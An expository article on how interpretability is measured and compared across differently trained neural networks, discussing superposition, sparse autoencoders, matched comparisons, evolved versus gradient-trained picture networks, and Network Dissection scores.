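# Measuring and comparing interpretability across differently trained models

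## What is being compared when one model is called more interpretable

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts step by step until the network does well on examples. People learn little about why a network answers as it does by looking at its weights, so interpretability research looks for other ways to explain it. The mechanistic branch of this research studies a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this branch at length.

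Most interpretability research looks for better tools to study finished networks. Some researchers instead change how a network is trained, hoping to make it easier to understand. Here, "training method" means everything that differs in how two models were produced: the objective, the data, regularisation (penalties on some kinds of solution), the optimiser that updates the weights, and any changes researchers made to the architecture to aid interpretation. This work leads to claims of the form "method A gives more interpretable models than method B".

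Claims that one model is more interpretable than another are hard to check when "interpretable" is undefined. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers declared models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word "refers to more than one concept". Researchers now report interpretability scores, but these are no easier to dispute if the quantity being scored is still undefined.

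### Neurons, features and overlapping directions

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation, for each input (in a language model, for each word or piece of a word). A neuron "fires" when its activation is high. A layer of two neurons turns every input into a pair of numbers, which we can plot as a point with one axis per neuron.

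A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a text mentions a dog or that it is in French. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that a mention of a dog moves the activations along the dog direction. The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not firmly commit to any of them. They were wary of restricting features to properties that people understand, because a network might represent something useful that nobody has a word for yet. A measure that counts only features people can name would give such a network a lower score.

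The two-neuron layer can also represent both features. In the simplest case, the dog direction is (1, 0) and the French direction is (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one concept and is called monosemantic. If the French direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead, neuron 1 has a value of 1 for an English text about a dog, 0.6 for a French text with no dog in it, and 1.6 for a French text about a dog. Neuron 1 is now polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated concepts, while neuron 2 still responds only to French. Measuring "how much dog" by how far the point lies along the dog direction now gives 0.6 for a French text with no dog in it. This false reading is called interference, and its size is the overlap of the two directions (their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6).

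With only two features, the mixing can be undone, because subtracting 0.75 times neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives the exact amount of dog. This is impossible with a third feature, because two neuron values cannot determine three unknowns and a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Representing more features than a layer has neurons, by letting their directions overlap, is called superposition. It is useful when features are rare, since they seldom appear together and a nonlinear step can filter out small false readings. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

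Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If the original perpendicular pair is rotated by 45 degrees, the directions still don't overlap and the plain reading is still exact, but neuron 2 now rises for both dogs and French. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the feature directions rather than by neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition, whatever the individual neurons respond to, while a study in which people try to label neurons may use the same phrase for a different quantity. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out, and polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it.

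If neurons mix features, researchers can look for the directions that represent individual features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time. Ideally, an SAE trained on the toy layer would have one entry for dogs and one for French, and a French text about a dog would activate both. Researchers can then score entries instead of neurons. However, the entries may not be features that the original network uses. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

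### Five choices behind a comparative claim

To test whether method A produces more interpretable models than method B, a researcher has to choose the units to score, the explanation to show, the evaluator, the rule for combining unit scores into one score for the model, and what to hold equal between the models. Each choice can change the result, but papers do not always state all five.

A unit may be a neuron, a channel (in an image network, one filter's output across the whole picture) or a direction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Neurons make sense as units only where the network treats them separately, typically because each neuron's value passes through its own nonlinear function. In a transformer's residual stream, the running total that its layers read from and add to, nothing singles out one axis over another. Even where neurons do make sense, opinion on using them has shifted.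 Superposition seemed to count against them, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a set of units as SAE directions, and about a hundred of them were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders, relatives of the SAE that learn to imitate what a layer does to its input, were better at reconstruction and at recovering fine-grained concepts, while pruned neurons were a more faithful substitute for the model. Many of the transcoder features were close copies of single neurons. There is no agreed default unit, and the choice affects how models compare. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, argue that scoring neurons can hide real differences between models, since superposition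 affects some more than others.

The evaluator sees only an explanation of the unit, such as the inputs that activate it most, a synthetic image, a heatmap or a written description. This explanation can be misleading. Neuron 1 in the toy layer responds most strongly to French texts about dogs, followed by English texts about dogs. French texts on other subjects, at 0.6, may not make the list of top inputs, and the neuron will then seem to respond only to dogs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) raised this concern in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Explanations based on extreme activations can miss a feature that drives a unit to, for example, 70% of its maximum.

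Then an evaluator, which may be a person, a language model or an embedding model, has to judge. An embedding model turns text and images into vectors that are closer together when their meanings are more similar. The evaluator's task matters as much as who or what the evaluator is. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features of six vision models and rate their own confidence. DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, received the highest confidence ratings but came last when people had to point to where a feature would appear in a new image.

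Which of two models is more interpretable can depend on whether we compare the number of interpretable neurons or their proportion, even when the data are the same. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) counts "Rosetta neurons", which behave alike in independently trained models and tend to respond to coherent concepts. Their number grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times the neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share of all neurons is only about 40% of the share in the smaller model.

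Readers probably disagree most about what to hold equal, because two models seldom match on everything. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories and, in some of them, let only a few neurons per layer fire at once. Their main sparse model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer (the part of a transformer that processes each word separately) and lets 8 fire. An ordinary, dense model with the same prediction error needs only an eighth of that width, so no dense model in the set could match the sparse one on both error and width. They therefore compared it with two dense models, one matched on error and the other on width.

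Their study also shows how to turn the loose claim that "sparse activation makes language models more interpretable" into one that can be tested. With all five choices specified, the test takes 100 random neurons from each model, and the language model GPT-4o-mini describes each neuron from the texts that activate it most. Using only that description, GPT-4o-mini then predicts which of 20 unseen passages activate the neuron, as half of them do. The claim is that accuracy, averaged over the neurons, will be higher for the sparse model than for a dense model with equal prediction error. The sparse model scored 0.866 and the dense model 0.605, where guessing gives 0.5. A dense model as wide as the sparse one scored 0.667, so width helps a little and sparsity helps much more.

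Korznikov and colleagues describe the gap between the sparse and dense models at equal error as a 43% improvement, a percentage that measures scores from zero. The sparse model's margin above chance is about three and a half times the dense model's. Both comparisons concern what GPT-4o-mini can describe in five-layer models trained on children's stories, which is much narrower than the general claim that the sparse model is more interpretable.

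### Three meanings of "interpretable"

In that restated claim, "interpretable" means that a model's individual units are easy to name. This is close to what Lipton called decomposability, meaning that each part has an intuitive explanation. Most available measures assess interpretability in this sense. They include the overlap between a unit's activity and a labelled concept, tests of whether people can predict when a unit fires, and automated explanation scores like the one above. Reconstruction measures for sparse autoencoders supplement these by checking how much of a layer's activity the named directions capture.

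In a second sense, a model is interpretable if the computation for a task is small enough to follow. This differs from the first sense because someone could name every neuron in a network without knowing how it closes a quotation mark. Lipton called this second property simulatability, and noted that by this standard a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, is less transparent than a compact neural network. The measure here is the size of a circuit, the subset of a model's parts and connections that is enough to perform a given task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most weights fixed at zero and found circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models of comparable pretraining loss. They called circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and spent about a researcher-day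 on each of three circuits to check that a person could understand them. One circuit counted brackets by averaging over the text, which implied that long lists would dilute the signal and mislead the model, and a test confirmed this. Some parts of these small circuits were not monosemantic across the wider training data, so a model can be interpretable in the second sense without being fully interpretable in the first.

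In the third sense, a model is more interpretable if an investigator can find out more about it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted known habits in language models, such as a preference for Italian food or a tendency to bring up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and tuned the models so that each habit appeared about equally often under every method. For two of their four main interpretability tools, one language model guessed the habit from the tool's output, and a second model that knew the habit scored the guess. The tools' success depended strongly on the training method, but the ranking of methods was not consistent across tools. A claim that one model is more interpretable in this sense therefore has to specify the tool used.

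Evidence that a model is interpretable in one sense is weak evidence that it is interpretable in the others. Shi and colleagues note that a feature can be easy to describe without being one the network uses. Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, the standard source of nameable units, but got so little valid signal that they left the method out of their main results. They tested only one set of small models and three habits, so the result is not conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that nameable units will help an investigator.

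### Comparing models with scores built to compare explanations

Many of the scores used to compare models' interpretability were first designed for another purpose. In 2020 Borowski and colleagues tested which kind of picture best explains a unit in an image network. They showed people reference images for a unit and asked which of two new images would also excite it. People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with natural ones. Every trial used the same network, Inception V1 (GoogLeNet), so anything about the network that made the right answer easy to guess raised the scores for both kinds of picture.

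*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) adapted the task to compare nine models, which removed that safeguard. The team recognized part of the problem. Earlier researchers had tuned the recipe for synthetic images mainly on GoogLeNet, so the team devised a procedure to set its most important parameters separately for each model. Guessing caused a less obvious problem. Colin and colleagues repeated the test on two of the nine models with reference images that carried almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, apparently because people could rule out the wrong image without understanding the unit. The original scores put ResNet-50 ahead, 83% to 80%, but when each model is measured from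 its own baseline, ViT-B/32 leads by 27 points to 23.

Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. Subtracting this baseline cannot change the ranking of two explanations of the same unit, because they share it, but it can determine which of two models ranks higher, because their baselines may differ.

Researchers likewise devised automated explanation scores to grade descriptions of units, and later used them to grade sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the scores to autoencoders trained on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, particularly for the larger models. Units from the random copies tended to fire on one or a few specific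 words, and such units are easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything. The scores graded the descriptions correctly, but using them to grade the model also requires a comparison with a null model, such as the random copy, which should score low on a measure of learned structure.

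## Choosing models that differ in training and little else

A difference between two models' interpretability scores is evidence about their training methods only if nothing else could have caused it. Models trained with different methods usually also differ in size, task performance and training time, and any of these can change a score.

### Size, accuracy and training time

Model size matters because a wider layer can give more features their own neurons. If the models from method A have wider layers, their neurons may be easier to name for that reason alone. Extra width can also make neurons harder to name, because the network may use it to represent new features instead of separating the ones it already represents.

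A less accurate model may look simpler because it has learned less. The toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained on common features had no interference because it dropped three of its five features. It would get a perfect score on a measure of interference, even though it ignored most of its input.

Training time is a separate problem, since a model that trained for longer may only be at a later stage of the same development. Dravid and colleagues counted Rosetta neurons, which behave alike across models, at several points in the training of Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters (weights). Between two copies that started from different random weights, they found 9,770 matches after 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 3,787 after 21 billion, and about 5,200 from 52 billion onwards. A researcher who took these matches as a sign of interpretability would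 find almost twice as many near the start of training as at the end, even with the same architecture, data and objective.

### What changes when a network gets bigger

That study is mainly about size. To divide each network's neurons into two populations, Dravid and colleagues ran the same 10 million tokens of text, or the same 50,000 images, through two independently trained models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. Two neurons are Rosetta neurons if each is the other's best match, and the rest are non-Rosetta. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend with size. Shuffling one model's inputs so that they no longer lined up with the other's left only 20 to 100 matches. The split requires no judgment about what a neuron means, so neither population is easier to interpret by definition.

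They then asked how selective each population was, which is harder to measure. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if "mammal" counts as one concept and polysemantic if it doesn't. There is no agreed definition, so the team used proxies. For language models, they compared each neuron's output direction with the direction for every token in the vocabulary and calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities. This statistic is high when a few values lie far from all the others. For vision models, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activate a neuron, with maps of where it fires, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. To check GPT-5.4's judgment, they had it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also calculated the kurtosis of each neuron's values before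 its nonlinear step, which works for both kinds of model.

The proxies gave similar results. In the language models, the average selectivity of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while non-Rosetta neurons stayed weakly selective. In OpenCLIP, a family of vision models, GPT-5.4 judged a larger share of Rosetta neurons monosemantic as model size increased, and a smaller share of non-Rosetta neurons. Rosetta neurons in larger language models also responded more to specialised text such as code and mathematics. One of them, in Pythia-6.9B, picked out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.98 out of 1. A non-Rosetta neuron that had also seemed to detect JavaScript scored 0.09.

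The team explains the pattern with a simple model of how a network divides up its neurons. The r-th most important feature has importance proportional to r to the power −β, with β above 1. A network of N neurons has a budget proportional to N for making features stand out in single neurons, with diminishing returns for each feature. If the network divides this budget optimally, the number of features that have a neuron mostly to themselves grows as N to the power 1/β. Their average isolation, meaning how far they stand out from everything else in their neuron, grows as N to the power 1 − 1/β. If 1/β is 0.6, a network with ten times the neurons isolates these features about two and a half times as well. The less important features stay mixed. The model assumes that networks of any size have more features than neurons, so the model's success is not independent evidence for superposition.

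The measured effect of model size therefore depends on which neurons a study scores. In the fully trained Pythia pairs, Rosetta neurons made up 517 of 3,072 neurons (17%) at the smallest size and 5,178 of 98,304 (5%) at the largest, so the average of a random sample would mostly describe the other, less selective neurons. A study that sampled at random could favour the small model, while one that scored only each model's clearest neurons could favour the large one.

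Larger models often train on more data, and the Pythia experiment helps to separate the two. Its five models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, process the same number of tokens at each training step. From roughly 50 billion tokens onwards, the number of Rosetta neurons grew in proportion to the number of neurons raised to the power of about 0.69. Accuracy still varies with size, because a larger model generally learns more from the same text. But at any one size, the number of Rosetta neurons barely changed between 52 billion and 300 billion tokens, which suggests that the trend comes from size more than from progress on the task.

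One exception in the study suggests that researchers can't measure the effect of size once and subtract it from every comparison. The image model DINOv2 follows the usual trend, but its successor DINOv3 does not. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps some statistics of its intermediate layers close to their values from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how the network organises features in its neurons. If so, the effect of size depends on the training method, and a correction estimated on one method may be wrong for another.

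### Four ways to match, and what each leaves unequal

Without a general correction, researchers have to make the models as similar as they can before scoring them. They have little control over this when they use models that other people trained, as in the human studies of nine and six vision models. When they train their own, they can keep four things the same.

The simplest quantity to match is the number of parameters. Models of equal size can still differ in accuracy and in the computation they used, and for sparse models it isn't obvious which parameters to count. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced the feedforward (MLP) layers of a transformer with a large pool of very small units, only a few of which are active at a time. In the largest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of the parameters in these layers. A dense model could match either the total number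 of parameters or the number active for each token, and these would be models of very different sizes.

Equal compute means that both methods get the same amount of arithmetic for training. Schug did this for five kinds of feedforward layer at four budgets. Within a budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, so Schug trained several sizes of each kind and compared the best ones. This is a sensible way to find out which method uses a budget best, but the best models differed in size and in how well they predicted text, the two things an interpretability comparison most needs to hold equal. Schug examined interpretability separately, in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, so the compute-matched results support only the claim about prediction.

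Researchers can also match models on loss (the error that training reduces) or accuracy, so that one doesn't look simpler just because it has learned less. Korznikov's team and Gao's team both chose dense models to compare with their sparse ones this way. The matched models often differ in size, however, and models with the same average loss or accuracy can still have learned different things. For example, two image classifiers might both have 70% accuracy, but one might be good at animals and the other at vehicles. If animals are easier to name, the first will seem more interpretable.

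The strictest option is equal behaviour, where the models give the same output for every input. Nobody can check every input to a language model, so researchers match models on something narrower, such as how often a planted habit appears. They can also train one model to copy another's outputs, but copying is itself a training method, so they are then comparing an original with a copy.

### A ranking that reverses

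In a hypothetical comparison, methods A and B each produce an image classifier of the same size, and a researcher measures the share of interpretable units in both. To compare the methods at equal accuracy, the researcher also measures this share in a checkpoint of B, a copy of its weights saved partway through training, when B had the same accuracy as A.

| Model (invented) | Accuracy | Interpretable units |
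|---|---|---|
| A, finished | 70% | 40% |
| B, finished | 76% | 30% |
| B, checkpoint | 70% | 42% |

Among the finished models, A is ahead by 10 points. At equal accuracy, B is ahead by 2 points, which could easily be sampling error unless the researcher scored thousands of units. B's units became harder to interpret as its accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, so A's lead might be mostly due to its accuracy never passing 70% rather than to method A.

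A defender of method A can object that B's checkpoint is an unfinished model. Training usually ends with a phase of ever smaller updates in which the weights settle. The checkpoint has not gone through that phase, so some of its features may be half-formed. The Pythia counts show that a network early in training can look quite different from the finished one. The defender can also object that nobody is going to use the checkpoint.

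The objection is fair, but the researcher could meet it by training a second B that finishes at 70%, either by making it smaller or by giving it a shorter schedule. If this model scores 36%, A is ahead again at equal accuracy, and the checkpoint probably scored 42% because its training was unfinished. A smaller B brings back the problem of size, so the shorter schedule is better where it works. Schug kept the size of the updates constant for most of the run and lowered it only over the last 20% of the tokens. With a schedule like this, the researcher could take a checkpoint from slightly before B reaches 70% and run only the final phase from there, which takes little compute. Alternatively, the researcher could try to bring A up to 76% with more data.

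Scoring both methods at many sizes and training lengths and plotting interpretability against accuracy is more informative but takes more compute. If A's curve lies above B's wherever they overlap, the choice of checkpoint no longer matters. If the curves cross, the researcher has to state the accuracy at which the claim holds. A researcher needs these curves to claim that method A makes units clearer. The first comparison is still valid for choosing between the two finished models, where it matters that one scores 40% and the other 30%.

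### Two networks that draw the same picture

Researchers can match networks on behaviour when there are few enough possible inputs to check them all. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) used networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Each hidden neuron also has one value per pixel, so a researcher can draw its complete behaviour as a picture too.

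One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next 15 by changing and recombining the networks behind them, sometimes adding neurons or connections. The search was open-ended. Visitors were given no target and often found pictures they had not been looking for, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered network that computes the same function. They then trained the same layered architecture from new random weights to reproduce the picture, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. After 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels, the SGD-trained network's skull looked identical to the evolved one.

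The two networks look very different inside. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the SGD network, most neurons show irregular, fine-grained patterns, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in different places, here the two halves of the skull, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They also varied one weight at a time, and found that one weight in the evolved network opens the skull's mouth and another makes it wink, while such changes in the SGD network only distort the picture.

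They judged all of this by eye. For print they chose weight changes that showed each network at its best while still being typical, and they put the full set online so anyone can check the contrast. It is large, but it would be more convincing if the people judging had not known which network was which. The team tested the most obvious objection, that the SGD network is just as orderly along directions other than its neurons. With principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, the SGD network looked slightly tidier but still much less tidy than the evolved one. Changing weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes, still distorted the SGD network's picture and left the evolved network's recognisable.

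Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) later turned the weight test into a score in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They add noise to each nonzero weight in turn and ask a vision-language model whether the picture still shows a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass. The evolved networks score 0.63 for the skull, 0.86 for the butterfly and 0.57 for the apple. The gradient-trained networks in their comparison, all heavily pruned, scored at most 0.18, 0.28 and 0.24. The difference therefore doesn't depend on human judgment, although the score is flawed because a weight that does nothing also passes.

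It is less clear how far findings from networks that draw one picture apply to larger networks. Kumar and colleagues point out that the picture shows a network's response to every possible input, so it corresponds to everything a language model can do, not to a single answer. The analogy is weakest for generalisation. The SGD network trained on every pixel, so it could reach a low error without using the picture's left-right symmetry. A language model has to handle text it has not trained on, so reusing what it has learned helps it more.

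For large models, their evidence comes mainly from outputs. GPT-3, released in 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, though GPT-4 no longer failed at this. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. A fractured representation would produce errors like these, but so might other things. They also cite studies of internals, including one of a network trained on the board game Othello that relied on many narrow rules about particular squares. They accept that more data might unify a network's representation, and suggest testing this by training on two skulls, then four, then eight. In a small experiment, Do and colleagues trained one network to draw three pictures, and the orderly structure disappeared even with a pruning method that had helped on single pictures, but three pictures are too few to show what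 happens with millions.

### What else differed between the evolved and the trained networks

Networks with the same architecture and output can still differ internally for several reasons. The comparison only tested SGD copying a picture that evolution had produced. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used evolution to copy Picbreeder pictures, and the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. Some of the disorder may therefore come from optimizing toward a fixed target, regardless of the algorithm.

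The evolved networks are also unusually sparse. In layered form, they have the same neurons as the SGD networks but use few of the possible connections, while SGD can use them all. Do and colleagues kept the evolved wiring, gave the remaining weights new random values and trained again by gradient descent. Many neurons were now symmetric, though the result was fragile and less orderly than the original. Kumar's team had tried SGD on the evolved wiring before converting it to layers, and all three runs got stuck without reproducing the skull, so success seems to depend on the details of the setup.

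Do and colleagues also started from dense trained networks and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features. Networks cut to the same number of weights by three standard pruning methods scored 0 on their test. Matching these networks on parameter count would have missed the important difference, which was which connections remained. The score also peaked at a particular depth, which varied from picture to picture. But the optimisers that reached lower training loss also got higher scores, so part of the difference among the pruned networks may come from how well they fit the picture.

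The claim that the two methods produce different internals still holds, because the evolutionary algorithm chose the wiring, which makes the wiring part of the training method. The cause is less certain, since sparse wiring may explain some of what looked like an effect of open-ended search. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) tests another ingredient by rerunning Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the parents instead of people. Changing the weights of a skull network from this run altered the picture fairly smoothly, and it mostly remained a skull, but no single weight cleanly controlled the mouth or an eye. Such control may depend on human taste, though one skull network is weak evidence.

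Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two people from the original comparison, returned to gradient descent in *Are UFOs Real?* and changed the objective. In one version, a second network compresses each neuron's picture to two numbers and tries to rebuild it, and the rebuilding error is added to the main network's loss. This favours regular patterns, which are easier to compress. On the butterfly, successful runs had more symmetric neurons than plain gradient descent, but the results varied with the random start. The team again judged by eye. Because the penalty directly favours regular patterns, a regular appearance is weaker evidence here than for the evolved networks.

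Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and held out half of the 9,312 problems. With the best version of the penalty, the median run solved at least 99% of the held-out problems after 8,000 steps, compared with 98,000 without the penalty. A compressing network with frozen random weights also helped in some versions, and in one of them the median run took 33,000 steps. This is evidence that the penalty helps a network learn, but the experiment didn't test whether people can understand the trained network.

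The penalty also made the networks' outputs match less closely. Both of the penalised butterfly networks that the team examined in detail drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well than the ordinary network did, so accuracy could again explain part of the difference. An easy check would be to stop training an ordinary network at the same pixel error and compare its neurons with those of the penalised networks.

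## Scoring neurons by how well they match a single concept

A researcher can test how easy the units of two comparable models are to name by checking each unit against a list of concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used this approach for the first systematic comparison of interpretability across training conditions. Its units were the channels of image networks, each of which produces an activation map, a coarse grid with one activation for each part of the picture. If a channel detects lamps, its map should be high where there is a lamp and low elsewhere, so the team scored each channel by how closely the high areas of its map matched the areas containing lamps.

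### Overlap with labelled regions

The labels came from Broden, a dataset the team assembled from five existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and most labels mark exact pixels.

To score a channel, the team ran every Broden image through the network and found the threshold that the channel's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. They enlarged each activation map to the size of its image and kept the region above the threshold. For each concept, they then calculated the intersection over union (IoU) by dividing the total area where the region and the label overlap by the total area that at least one of them covers, with both totals taken over all images.

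Suppose there are only two images. In the first, a lamp covers 30 pixels, the channel's region covers 20, and the two overlap on 10, so the intersection is 10 and the union is 40. The second image has no lamp, but the channel's region covers 10 pixels, which adds nothing to the intersection and 10 to the union. The IoU for "lamp" is 10/50, or 0.2.

A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. Even a precise channel can have a low IoU, because the activation threshold limits the size of its region. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, a channel whose region covers 0.5% of all pixels cannot score above 0.05, even if it never fires outside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts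 with at least one detector, so ten channels that detect lamps count once.

The team also asked people whether the automatic labels fitted. The test used AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers, and included only channels whose meaning people had agreed on. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the phrases that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. Some of the gap between automatic and human labels comes from the vocabulary, since a channel that detects a concept missing from Broden gets no credit, even if its meaning is obvious to people.

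### Dropout, batch normalisation and training length

To compare training conditions, Bau and colleagues started from an AlexNet trained on 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of scene, and changed one condition at a time. The architecture and data stayed the same, and accuracy varied only between 49.2% and 50.5%, so this was close to a matched comparison.

Three networks trained from new random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, which gives a rough idea of how much the score varies by chance. The baseline used dropout in the layers after the convolutional ones. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely on a few of them. Without it, the last convolutional layer had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Whether this makes the network less interpretable depends on whether texture detectors count as much as object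 detectors.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values to a standard average and spread during training, had a clearer effect. The network that used it in every convolutional layer had the highest accuracy, at 50.5%, but far fewer detectors.

To study training length, the team scored snapshots of the baseline. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the data. The layer as a whole did not go through a texture stage first. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, tracks individual channels, some of which changed concept during training. One channel was detecting snowy mountains by step 2,446, while two others detected roads before they ended up detecting cars and aeroplanes.

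The score also depends on width. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's later layers and tripled its last convolutional layer from 256 channels to 768. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point, but the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few new concepts. When Zhou and colleagues compared architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors, but VGG had the most relative to its number of channels. They preferred the plain count because it reflects how many concepts a network covers. That is a sensible reason, but the count favours wide layers.

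### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual channels are more meaningful than random combinations of channels. An earlier study had found that the combinations were just as meaningful. If so, scoring single channels would reveal little about the network, because any other set of directions would score as well.

They took the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and applied a random rotation, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old channels. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it and the network then gives exactly the same outputs as before. But the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the angle. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of unique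 detectors fell in both. They also retrained the later layers from scratch on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the later layers could use the rotated version nearly as well.

This is good evidence that training places concepts on individual channels much more often than chance would. It also shows the main weakness of using neuron scores to compare models. The original and rotated layers represent the same things, but the original has five times as many detectors. A neuron score therefore depends on both what a model represents and whether those features line up with single neurons, as in the toy layer rotated by 45 degrees. If method A's model has more detectors than method B's, it may represent more concepts that people can name, or it may represent the same concepts but align them better with single neurons.

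Alignment matters to anyone who plans to read a network neuron by neuron, and the rotated layer is worse for that purpose. Trained networks are also less free to rotate than the experiment might suggest, because applying a nonlinear step to each channel separately tends to align features with channels. The training method can strengthen or weaken this tendency.

Bau and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation lowers the score by making it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training, with an effect similar to their random rotations, but they did not test this. The rescaling cannot have lowered the score directly, because the threshold depends only on how a channel's activations rank against each other, and multiplying them all by ten leaves its region unchanged. The network's accuracy shows that it kept what it needed to recognise scenes. However, it could be recognising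 them from properties that Broden doesn't include or that people have no word for, in which case it really would have lost understandable content.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by training a simple linear classifier for each concept, such as lamps, to find the combination of channels that best identifies it in each network, then comparing the classifiers on new images. If the network with batch normalisation catches up, its concepts were only rotated away from individual channels; otherwise, it represents less that people can name. Without such a test, the result supports only the claim that batch normalisation makes individual channels harder to name.

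### Scores based on how similar the images are

Network Dissection needs a large labelled dataset and can find only the concepts in it. Newer scores drop the list of concepts and measure whether the inputs that activate a unit resemble each other. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed one called the MonoSemanticity score. The similarity sᵢⱼ of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors from an embedding model, and it is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The unit's activations are rescaled so that the weakest in the dataset is 0 and the strongest is 1. If aᵢ is the rescaled activation for image i, then

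score = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but only a weighted average fits its description and its scores of up to 1.00.)

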